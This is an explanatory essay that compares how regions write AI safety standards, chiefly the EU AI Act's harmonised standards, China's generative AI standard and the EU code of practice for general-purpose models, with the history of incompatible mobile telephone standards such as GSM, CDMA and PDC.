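# Regional AI safety standards compared with the history of mobile telephone standards: fragmentation and interoperability

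## What standards are, and how they can be incompatible

A standard is a written, agreed specification of how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Mobile telephones depend on standards because a handset from one company has to work with another company's network. In the 1980s and 1990s, Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea adopted mobile standards that could not work with one another. Over the next two decades, the industry joined these systems and then largely replaced them with common ones.

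Regions are now writing safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI). China's national standard for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. The first European standard written for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, began to apply in October 2026. The two standards set different requirements. Whether the history of mobile telephone standards is a guide to what happens next depends partly on which of several kinds of standard these are.

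### Who writes standards, and when they bind

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that experts agree by consensus and a recognised body approves, "for common and repeated use". Roberts and Ziosi (2025) adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, prefer a plainer one, "commonly agreed-upon ways of doing something", and distinguish standards from the many published lists of AI principles. A principle such as fairness gives engineers very little guidance on what to build or measure, and a standard is supposed to provide that guidance.

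Tan's *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* (2001) classifies standards by whether they come from firms, standards institutions or governments. A single company's design can become the standard simply because everyone uses it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, the software platform for running AI workloads on NVIDIA's chips. Most standards, though, come from committees. Some committees belong to industry consortia, and others to national bodies such as Britain's BSI or regional bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards. The main international bodies are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

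ISO and IEC are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes, and they run a joint committee on AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes that committee as the most active in the field but slow, because it waits for proposals from its members and because ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years.

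World Trade Organization (WTO) rules draw a line that everyday speech blurs. A standard is voluntary, as ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains, and a mandatory rule about a product is a "technical regulation". A voluntary standard can still acquire force in several ways:

- A legislature or regulator can cite it in law. Roberts and Ziosi call this widespread, since it spares the state from writing the technical detail itself.
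- A regulator can write it into a licence. The American telecommunications regulator did this for the country's first mobile system, according to Tan.
- The law can reward its use. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and cited in the Official Journal) gains a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the law.
- A large customer can demand it in a contract.

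WTO rules also push countries to base their own standards on international ones, except where an international standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate", in the words of the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. A country that wants its own standard can usually use that exception.

### Compatibility standards and safety standards

A compatibility standard lets separately made products work together. Roberts and Ziosi use the example of railway gauge, since tracks of two different widths do not make one usable line. A safety standard specifies how someone must manage, measure or limit a risk, whether or not the product connects to anything. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi wrote that AI "is not like a rail gauge". They found comparatively little demand for compatibility standards between AI companies' systems, because one company's model seldom has to connect to another's.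 That judgement may be becoming outdated, since AI agents that operate other software do need shared ways of connecting to it. It still seems right for safety, however, because whether an output is dangerous does not depend on how the model connects to other systems.

Phones also have safety standards, although these rarely come up in histories of the mobile standards wars. They show that the term "safety standard" covers at least three things.

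**Rules for management processes** govern how an organisation works, so a company could follow them well and still produce a model that gives bad answers. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a security scheme in which auditors examine how an equipment maker develops its products and handles flaws in them. The AI counterpart is EN 18286, the European standard mentioned above. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a specification for a quality management system, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory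 purposes* (2026).

**Test methods** specify how to measure something. To measure how much radio energy a phone deposits in the body, a laboratory holds the transmitting phone against a head-shaped shell filled with liquid that absorbs energy much as tissue does. A robot arm moves a probe through the liquid. An international standard defines the shell, the liquid and the positions. For AI, Roberts and Ziosi point to ISO/IEC TS 12791, which sets out statistical measures of bias and ways to treat it. They doubt how well it applies to large language models, because its drafters did not have those models specifically in mind.

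**Limits on results** define what score is good enough. In the United States, a phone may deposit at most 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any one gram of tissue. The European limit for the head and trunk is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. The European limit is looser on both counts, since averaging over more tissue smooths out hot spots. For AI, China's national standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires that at least 90 per cent of sampled output contain none of 31 listed risks. It also bars developers from collecting training data from any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

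Regions can share a test method without sharing a limit, and the reverse. A laboratory can calculate both the one-gram and the ten-gram average from a single scan of the liquid-filled head, so testing against both the American and European limits does not double all of the work. Sharing a limit but not a method is worse, because matching limits mean little if the tests differ. Two regions might both require 90 per cent clean answers but use different questions, and a model that passes easily on mild questions may fail on hostile ones.

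Someone also has to show that a product or organisation meets the standard, a process called conformity assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment* divides it into three activities. Testing determines a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory. Inspection is regular checking against set criteria. Certification is a written assurance from an independent body, and ISO does not issue it. Regions can also disagree about conformity assessment, since they may agree on the full text of a standard and still refuse to accept test results from each other's laboratories.

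### How a phone reaches a network

In a mobile network, the phone exchanges radio signals with a base station, the equipment on a mast or rooftop that serves the surrounding area, or cell. Cables or radio links connect the base station to the core network, the operator's central computers, which track each phone's location, route calls and data, and record what to charge. The SIM card, a small chip that is removable in most phones, holds the subscriber's identity and a secret key.

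When the owner switches the phone on, it scans the frequencies its radio can receive for the signal that base stations broadcast continuously. It locks on to the signal's timing, decodes the network's identity and sends a request to join. The core network replies with a random number. The SIM combines this number with its secret key and returns an answer, which the network compares with the one the subscriber's home operator has calculated from its own copy of the key. If the two match, the network connects the phone. Abroad, the visited network has to get the expected answer from the home operator, so the two core networks need a common signalling protocol and the two companies need a contract.

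The process can fail at any of these steps. The phone's radio may not cover the local frequencies. If it does, the phone may still be unable to decode the signal. Some digital systems have callers take turns in very short time slots, while others let everyone transmit at once and separate the callers by code. A phone built only for time slots cannot decode the second kind. Even if the radio link works, the core networks may be unable to check the subscriber. In each case the user finds out at once, because there is no service.

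Each "generation" of mobile telephony is a family of technologies that may include several rival standards. The dates given are when the first commercial networks opened.

| Generation | From | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First (1G) | around 1980 | Analogue voice, with a separate radio channel for each call |
| Second (2G) | early 1990s | Digital voice, more callers on the same frequencies, text messages |
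| Third (3G) | early 2000s | Faster data, enough for mobile internet |
| Fourth (4G) | around 2010 | Everything, including voice, can travel as internet-style data |
| Fifth (5G) | around 2019 | Higher speeds, shorter delays, many more connected devices |

Tan counts six major incompatible first-generation mobile systems in Europe. A subscriber's service generally stopped at the national border unless the neighbouring country used the same system. Manufacturers could not build the same equipment for the whole continent, which kept it expensive. In the second generation, Europe used GSM, the United States and Korea used CDMA, and Japan used PDC.

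### Four degrees of interoperability

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, a connection between systems, from regulatory interoperability, an intentional overlap between different countries' rules. Incompatibility comes in degrees. For regulation, one way to judge the degree is by what a company that has satisfied one region's rules must do again to enter another.

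| Arrangement | What the regions share | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One identical standard | The whole text | Nothing, provided each region accepts the other's tests |
| Shared standard with local options | The main text, with some settings or modules left to each country | The local part |
| Separate standards with mutual recognition | An agreement to accept each other's test reports or certificates | Little or no assessment in the second region |
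| Separate standards linked only by a crosswalk | A table matching one set of requirements to the other | Whatever has no match, and usually the assessment too |

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), reports that South Korea has moved towards identical standards by adopting dozens of ISO/IEC AI standards as Korean ones. A shared standard can also allow local options. The 4G specifications, for example, list many frequency bands, and each country opens only some of them. An AI safety test built the same way would fix how testers draw and score a sample of answers, and leave each country to supply the languages and the list of prohibited content.

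The sources use "mutual recognition" in a weaker and a stronger sense, and the stronger requires a government to give up much more. ISO describes the weaker sense, in which countries recognise the *results* of each other's testing and certification. European authorities would then accept a report from a laboratory in Seoul that had tested a product against the European standard. Chin and colleagues define the term in the stronger sense, as accepting that the other country's *rules* are good enough, so a product tested only against the Korean standard could enter Europe.

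A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, does not require a government to give up anything. Singapore has published crosswalks between AI Verify, its voluntary AI testing framework, and both the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such a table can save a company a lot of reading, but it does not oblige any regulator to accept anything. It may also reveal mostly gaps. BSI (2026) compared the requirements of Article 17 of the AI Act with two international management standards and found that neither had an equivalent to the duty to report serious incidents.

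Chin and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the ground between these extremes. They use three terms:

- *Ethical interoperability* is the capacity of institutions to cooperate across different moral frameworks.
- *Legal interoperability* is the ability of different regulatory systems to work together across jurisdictions.
- *Technical interoperability* is the ability of systems to exchange information and use what they receive.

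A report funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime calls legal interoperability a "third way" between fragmentation, where each country's rules stand alone, and harmonisation, where countries unify their law. It argues that too much harmonisation can leave a country unable to suit its own circumstances, while too little hinders trade and cooperation. In the table above, local options and mutual recognition fit this middle ground best. The report also lists harmonisation among the means of achieving legal interoperability, so the boundary between the two is not clean. It studies China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the EU or the United States.

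Its case for the middle also depends on the best rules winning. Chin and colleagues say some competition between regulators is healthy on that condition. The condition is far from assured for safety rules. Faveri and colleagues say one purpose of regulatory interoperability is to prevent "regulatory venue shopping", in which an international company picks the jurisdiction whose rules suit it.

### When the wrong standard does not stop the product

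A phone built to the wrong network standard cannot connect, but an AI model tested to the wrong safety standard still runs. Its answers reach a user in Paris or Seoul in the same way whether its developer followed the European standard, the Chinese one or none. In this respect, an AI safety standard is much more like the limit on a phone's radio energy than the standard for its radio link. A phone that exceeds the American limit can still make calls, but the law prohibits its sale.

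So AI developers may lack the pressure that brought phone makers together. Roberts and Ziosi observe that companies readily adopt compatibility standards because doing so gains them customers, whereas standards against harm typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure. The problems caused by fragmentation are also harder to see in AI. A developer may pay for near-duplicate tests, or hold a model back from a region. More worryingly, a model may pass one region's tests without being checked for dangers that concern regulators in another, and regulators may be unable to tell this from each other's reports. But a second, different test can also catch dangers that the first one missed, whereas a second, incompatible radio link offers little comparable benefit.

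A common phone standard could be judged by whether calls went through, while the test for AI safety standards is whether a regulator in one region can use safety evidence from another and would be right to rely on it.

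## How regions came to choose different mobile phone standards

A phone from one region could not connect in another because separate bodies, each with its own powers and reasons, had chosen the standards. They made the main choices between 1982 and 1994, when few people owned a mobile phone. The launch years below come from Funk's *The Co-Evolution of Technology and Methods of Standard Setting*, except Korea's, which comes from the trade press.

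| Region | Digital standard | Who chose it | First commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | GSM | A committee of network operators, with backing from governments | 1992 |
| United States | TDMA, CDMA, GSM and iDEN | Each operator for itself | 1992 (TDMA) |
| Japan | PDC | The dominant operator, NTT, with the government's consent | 1993 |
| Korea | CDMA | The government, on the advice of a state research institute | 1996 |

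Mobile networks all depended on the state for spectrum, the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies. According to *Wireless Infrastructure* (Cowhey and Aronson, 2009), governments at the time usually assigned each band of frequencies to one use, licensed a small number of companies, and often dictated the technology as well. Their stated reasons were to prevent interference and make equipment cheaper.

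### Europe: one standard by agreement

Western Europe had no common mobile phone system at the start of the 1980s. Britain adapted the American analogue standard, AMPS, to its own frequencies. The Nordic countries jointly developed NMT, and France, Germany and Italy each built a national system. At the end of 1993, Western Europe still had only 7.4 million analogue subscribers among more than 300 million people, according to *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013). The book is detailed, but it is an insider's history, since Hillebrand chaired the committee responsible for GSM from 1996 to 2000.

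Europe got a chance to start again when a world radio conference opened frequencies around 900 MHz to mobile services in 1979. In June 1982 the Dutch delegation warned CEPT, the association of Western Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations, that countries would soon fill this band with incompatible systems, and that Europe would then lose its last chance of a common system in the twentieth century. The Nordic administrations agreed. That year CEPT recommended two strips of 25 MHz each for a future mobile system, according to its *ERC Decision of 24th October 1994* (1994). In November it set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials, GSM, became the name of the standard.

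Most members of the working party were the monopoly operators that ran each country's telephone network. They were writing a standard for equipment they would buy themselves, so their agreement carried more weight than a standards committee's usually does.

The Dutch and Nordic delegations drew up a plan for a new system to start in the early 1990s, although many delegates had expected to harmonise the existing ones. France and Germany were meanwhile preparing an interim analogue system, S900. In autumn 1984 they dropped it and committed to the working party's standard. If they had built S900, two of Europe's largest countries would still have been paying for recent equipment when the common system arrived.

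Delegations disagreed most about the radio link. By the working party's meeting in Madeira in February 1987, all except the French and German delegations favoured a narrowband design, in which eight callers take turns on a 200 kHz channel. France and Germany wanted much wider channels with more callers on each. A vote could hardly settle this, because a standard without the French and German networks would not have been European. According to *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007), the French and German administrations held a series of meetings in March and April, first with the manufacturer Alcatel, then with each other, and then with the heads of the British and Italian administrations. On 19 May the parties signed what Dupuis calls a "peace treaty", and the narrowband design won.

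The dispute caused little delay because the engineers had kept refining that design in the meantime. The final version also included a French proposal, frequency hopping, in which a call jumps between channels to average out interference. Every phone had to support frequency hopping, but each operator could choose whether to use it on its network.

Governments and operators then made three commitments that created a market for the GSM design. In one of them, ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed a declaration in Bonn that supported the specification and called for a formal agreement among operators, according to the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*.

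On 25 June 1987 the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), which required each member state to reserve two 9 MHz strips of spectrum exclusively for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991. Each state also had to plan for the service to take over the full 25 MHz strips as demand grew. The directive defines the service as one that every member state provides "to a common specification" and that a subscriber from one member state can use in any other. It does not name GSM, but only GSM fitted that description. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, can therefore call GSM a mandated standard, while Cowhey and Aronson note that the standard itself was voluntary and that European policy made it compulsory in practice.

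The third commitment came from the operators, who signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Stephen Temple, the British official who had proposed it, recalls in Ericsson's company history that it contained just two undertakings, that each operator would build its next network to the common standard and that it would have the network running in 1991. Manufacturers now knew they would have buyers, and when. GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007) lists 15 operators from 13 countries as signatories, with Spain signing three days after the rest, while Hillebrand and colleagues give 14 countries.

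Governments reinforced the promise by licensing a second operator in each country to compete with the old monopoly, as Britain had already done. They did so explicitly to support GSM, according to *GSM MOU* (Temple, 2007). They chose the new operators by "beauty contest", a comparison of the applicants' plans. Temple credits one of them, Mannesmann in Germany, with driving the supply of handsets, because it had "no other choice". Unlike an established operator, it could not earn money from an analogue network while it waited for GSM phones.

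In autumn 1988 the operators signed ten contracts for network equipment, which Hillebrand and colleagues regard as the point of no return. In the second quarter of 1989 the working party moved from CEPT to a new body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Manufacturers, who had previously attended only as part of the operators' delegations, could take part in ETSI in their own right. ETSI froze the first set of specifications, some 5,000 pages, in January 1990. Commercial networks opened from 1992, a little later than the memorandum had promised.

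The European Commission's role in this is debatable. *International cooperation and the logic of networks* stresses its "pivotal supranational leadership", but the dates only partly support that. The Dutch proposal, the working party and the Franco-German decision to drop S900 all came before 1986, when the Commission proposed reserving the 900 MHz band, according to GSMA's *Our history*. However, the operators had no legal power to clear the spectrum in a dozen countries at once, and the Commission could start that process.

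GSM also helped European manufacturers. Temple writes that the Franco-German research programme had planned to share patents royalty-free, and that the operators tried to give other companies equal terms but did not entirely succeed. Motorola, an American company with many GSM patents, settled a licensing dispute by exchanging patent licences with the largest European suppliers. Smaller suppliers and Japanese ones complained that these terms favoured the biggest European companies. Cowhey and Aronson judge that the bargain was mainly meant to hold off Asian competitors.

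### The United States: one standard, then four

The United States began the 1980s with a common standard, which Europe lacked. In April 1981 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial spectrum, published the specification for AMPS and required every mobile operator to follow it. The FCC later explained in the Federal Register (2002) that it wanted subscribers to be able to use their phones in other parts of the country, and to switch between the two operators in their home area without buying another phone, which was then expensive. There were more than 700 such areas, and in each the FCC gave one licence to the local telephone company and awarded the other through hearings and, later, lotteries.

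By the late 1980s, analogue networks in some American cities were running out of capacity. This time the industry chose the replacement, and after some debate it settled on TDMA, a time-slot system like GSM but incompatible with it. McCaw Cellular was one of the first companies to install it. American operators could not use GSM because nobody made GSM equipment for their 850 MHz band.

Several large operators hesitated to adopt TDMA. In 1989 Qualcomm, a small company in San Diego, demonstrated its CDMA technology to one of them, PacTel, and also interested Ameritech and Nynex. A Qualcomm executive told Gregson that these companies hoped for 10 to 20 times the capacity of an analogue network, while TDMA offered two or three times (*20 Years*, 2001). These figures come from a vendor, but they explain why operators would wait for an untried system. The industry approved CDMA as a second standard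 in 1993.

The FCC then released a large amount of new spectrum around 1,900 MHz for personal communications services. *New Personal Communications Services* (FCC, 1994) gave the goals as competition, a variety of services, rapid deployment and wide coverage. The commission divided 120 MHz into six blocks and sold them region by region, as just over 2,000 licences. The first auction ran from December 1994 to March 1995. By then, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator, according to Gandal and colleagues.

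The licences did not specify a technology, so operators chose among four digital standards: CDMA, TDMA, Motorola's iDEN, and GSM, which could now enter the country on the new frequencies. Gregson's interviewees say the choice depended on each operator's spectrum, the cost of upgrading, and the analogue equipment it already owned. One adds that customers were changing operators frequently, and a company could expect to keep more of them if its phones did not work on other networks. The FCC had imposed a single standard in 1981 to prevent this kind of lock-in.

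Cowhey and Aronson explain the FCC's change of mind by its norm of technological neutrality, the idea that the regulator should leave the choice of technology to the market. In 2002 the FCC also observed that phones had become much cheaper and that operators often subsidised them, so having to replace one was less of a barrier to switching. The older rule limited the effects of having competing digital standards, because operators in the original band still had to run AMPS. A phone that combined a digital system with AMPS could fall back on analogue service wherever its own digital network was missing.

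### Japan: a standard under one operator's control

Japan had a national analogue system controlled by its national operator, much as France and Germany did. It kept this arrangement for the digital generation. Funk reports that the government allowed NTT DoCoMo, the mobile company spun out of the former monopoly NTT, to define the analogue standard and, at first, the digital one. DoCoMo also specified the phones, which manufacturers built to order. The government could have decided otherwise, and in the mid-1990s it told DoCoMo that its third-generation system would have to follow a global standard.

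Cowhey and Aronson explain PDC as industrial policy. They argue that Japan chose standards different enough from other countries' to hinder foreign suppliers and favour a few Japanese ones. As evidence, they cite trade disputes in which the US government first pressed Japan to reform its standard-setting and purchasing, then insisted that it license an operator that planned to use Motorola's technology, and finally pushed it to reallocate spectrum so that this operator could compete in Tokyo. These disputes show that the market was hard to enter. They are weaker evidence of what Japanese officials intended, because a dominant operator that designed a network purely for its own convenience might also have ended up with a standard nobody else used.

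PDC made some headway elsewhere in Asia but never flourished outside Japan. One likely reason is that PDC service began in 1993, five years after European operators had ordered their GSM equipment. Adopting PDC would also have meant using a system that one Japanese company controlled. Japanese manufacturers had little need to promote PDC abroad. According to Cowhey and Aronson, the large, closed home market gave the manufacturers high volumes and good margins, and they used the profits to adapt their equipment to other countries' standards.

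### Korea: an American technology for a Korean industry

Korea had no digital mobile technology of its own. In 1989 its government set up a national project to develop one, according to ETHW's *CDMA Commercialization Milestone Honored*. According to the trade magazine Voice&Data, the Ministry of Communication gave the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, 55 million dollars to do the work. Samsung, Goldstar (now LG), Hyundai and Maxon joined as manufacturers.

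ETRI chose CDMA rather than TDMA, which American operators were about to install. Its reasons were partly technical. ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened* credits CDMA with ten times the capacity of analogue systems and three times that of TDMA, and with better sound. The industrial argument was at least as important. In another account, ETRI (2015) recalls that nobody had yet commercialised CDMA, so a country that mastered it early could end its technological reliance on developed countries and enter world markets independently. ETRI had to persuade the government, universities and companies, all of which were reluctant. It signed a joint development agreement with Qualcomm on 6 May 1991, two years before the American industry approved CDMA as a standard.

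Qualcomm had reason to agree because it was small and needed a customer. Voice&Data describes Qualcomm's willingness to work with ETRI as the key to the decision. Korea IT Times' *CDMA comes into commercial use* adds that ETRI paid $17 million and sent 20 employees to Qualcomm for a year to learn the technology. These details are less certain because the article dates the deal to the end of 1992, which conflicts with ETRI's own date.

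The ministry originally planned trials for 1996 and service for 1997, but it moved the trials forward to 1994 because subscriber numbers were growing faster than expected. According to Voice&Data, the government decided in 1993 to make CDMA the national standard. *Development of CDMA cellular mobile communications system in Korea* (Lee, 1994), a paper by an ETRI researcher, confirms that the government had done so by August 1994. Korea Mobile Telecommunications began commercial service in Inchon on 1 January 1996 and then extended it to Pusan and Seoul, according to RCR Wireless.

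The policy achieved much of what ETRI had wanted. LG supplied most of the first network, and Samsung won a contract to sell the American operator Sprint 300,000 phones in 1997 and a million in 1998. But Korea still depended on foreign companies. RCR Wireless' *CDMA Receives a Cool Reception in South Korea* reports that the American company AT&T signed a five-year equipment contract, which it valued at 540 million dollars, with Korea Mobile Telecommunications. Korean manufacturers also paid Qualcomm royalties for many years on the phones they sold at home and on those they exported.

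### Committees choose, and markets spread the choice

In these four histories, the market did not simply choose among rival products. *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global industry standards* (Funk and Methe, 2001) proposes a model that combines committees and markets. According to the summary of this model in *Market and Committee Mechanisms in Setting Global Standards* (Funk, 2002), national and regional committees selected most mobile standards. Markets then turned some of these into global standards, because a standard becomes more attractive as more people use it.

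Forecasts of how many people will use a standard connect the two stages. Suppose that designing phones and chips for a new standard costs 500 million dollars. That adds 100 dollars to the cost of each phone if manufacturers sell 5 million, but only 10 dollars if they sell 50 million. A country choosing a standard therefore cares less about how many people use it today than about how many will use it in ten years. When a large country or region commits to a single standard, the forecast rises before anyone has bought a phone, which gives other countries a reason to join. Funk and Methe add that governments can also influence the forecast by deciding how much competition to allow, which affects demand, and how open the standard is to other manufacturers.

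Europe fits the model well. In September 1987 GSM had no users, but operators across most of Western Europe had promised to adopt it. By March 1993 Nokia expected GSM networks in 40 countries by the end of 1994. The analogue generation had followed a similar pattern. At the end of 1986, more than 80 per cent of the world's subscribers used NMT, AMPS or a variant of AMPS, all open standards, while the closed national systems of France, Germany, Italy and Japan had grown little. Some countries followed Europe for reasons other than forecasts. Cowhey and Aronson note that African administrations had long-standing ties to European suppliers and adopted Europe's frequency plans, as they had before.

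The European committee on mobile phone standards consisted largely of monopoly buyers, and when it deadlocked in 1987, senior officials made the decision.

The American case fits the model less well. Industry committees approved more than one digital standard, the FCC declined to choose between them, and no single standard won the market. In 2003 Gandal and colleagues found nearly equal nationwide coverage for CDMA, TDMA and GSM. They suggest this is because the networks connect behind the radio link, so a CDMA subscriber can call a GSM subscriber. Customers therefore lose little by picking the less popular system, provided that its coverage is good. The network effect, the gain each user gets when more people use the same system, is weaker for phones than one might expect, because it comes mostly from cheaper equipment and wider roaming and hardly at all from the number of people one can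 call.

Other countries did not adopt Japan's standard, PDC, even though a large country's commitment to a single standard should have given them a reason to. Funk and Methe can account for this, since their model includes openness and one operator controlled PDC. But PDC's late start would also explain it, and one case is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Korea is the hardest case for the model to explain. In May 1991 any forecast would have favoured GSM over CDMA, which had no commercial network anywhere. A government that wanted only cheap phones would have chosen GSM, but ETRI preferred a smaller expected market in which Korean companies could be among the first suppliers. The model better explains what happened next. Korea made CDMA compulsory, which guaranteed it a national market, much as the Copenhagen memorandum had guaranteed a market for GSM.

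Funk and Methe based their model on the mobile phone industry, so its success in explaining the European case does not independently confirm it. The model is better at explaining why some standards spread than why a government would choose an unpopular one.

### Five causes of the split

At least five causes were at work, and with only four regions it is impossible to measure how much each contributed.

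- Spectrum licensing gave governments their power over standards, and it also limited what they could choose. Europe had a band that it could clear for a common system. In the United States, other users already occupied the frequencies that Europe had picked, and satellite companies wanted some of the alternatives. AI developers do not need a comparable licence to reach users, so regulators who want to impose a safety standard have to find another lever.
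- State mandates account for the single standards in Europe and Korea, and Japan's government got a similar result by leaving the choice to one company. National attitudes to regulation are a poor explanation for who used mandates. The FCC imposed a standard in 1981 and declined to in 1994.
- Domestic suppliers stood to gain in every region. This helps to explain why Japan and Korea did not simply buy GSM. It does not explain why European countries, several of which had manufacturers of their own, managed to agree.
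- Timing determined which technologies were available. Europe settled its radio design in May 1987, two years before Qualcomm's demonstration to PacTel. Korea was choosing just after that demonstration, when CDMA was promising enough to attract a government and new enough that no foreign manufacturer was far ahead.
- Existing networks affected how much a region had to gain from a common standard. Europeans could not use their phones across most borders, so a shared digital system offered them something new. Americans could already travel across a continent with an AMPS phone, and AMPS remained as a fallback when their operators went separate ways.

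## How regional AI safety standards arise, and how far they differ

AI regulators have no spectrum licences to withhold, so each region has had to find another way to get companies to follow its standards. The EU gives legal protection to companies that follow its standards and fines those that break the underlying law. China requires providers of public chatbots to register before launch. South Korea and California set duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Japan and Singapore mostly publish guidance, and India combines guidance with a binding rule on labelling.

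These choices also affect who writes the details. Standards bodies write them in Europe, a national committee under the internet regulator does in China, and companies largely write their own in California.

### The European Union: how a standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples of high-risk AI. The requirements are general; Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no way to measure this. The EU has written much of its product law this way since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements, as the European Ombudsman explains.

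Harmonised standards supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how they come about:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
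4. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins to apply.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, the standard on quality management. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, an authority that doubts the company's quality management will have to show that it falls short of Article 17. The Commission has not yet cited a standard on the quality of training data, so the company will have to show for itself that its data complies.

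Some EU product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, rather than use an outside assessor, if they have followed harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. If the standards leave even one requirement uncovered, the manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessor.

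### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025), and by April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). The Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after its revised request. The standards bodies missed both deadlines (European Parliament Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025).

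In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. That date may be optimistic, since CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are expected only by April 2027.

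The delay is partly due to the subject being new and technically complex, but the EU's own conditions probably added to it. The revised request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and with "Union values and principles". ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but the European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's, and asked for a new standard. The new standard fits European law better, but it required more drafting and added another difference from the rest of the world.

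Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Some governments argued that companies could not meet them without technical standards. The EU postponed the duties through Regulation 2026/1744, which it adopted on 8 July and which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU gave the late standards as one reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities and assessment bodies.

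The dates are now fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing. But the regulation exempts many systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

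EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, three months before the Commission cited it. It covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Standards for the other areas, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, are still in development.

The GSM working party took more than seven years to freeze its first specifications, whereas EN 18286 reached the Official Journal less than three and a half years after the first request. Delays to the GSM specifications held back the product, because operators could not open a network without them. Companies can sell recruitment software without a standard, so the delay in the AI standard held back the law instead.

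### The code that stands in for European standards on general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these duties as of October 2026. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

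The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes as risks from the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

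A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, it must test the model for these risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send a report justifying the decision to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

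The code leaves each company to decide what level of risk is acceptable, by defining its own risk tiers and explaining how it will use them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains that its text leaves room for judgement because identifying the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". That seems a fair description of the science, but it means two signatories could get the same test result, reach different decisions, and both comply with the code.

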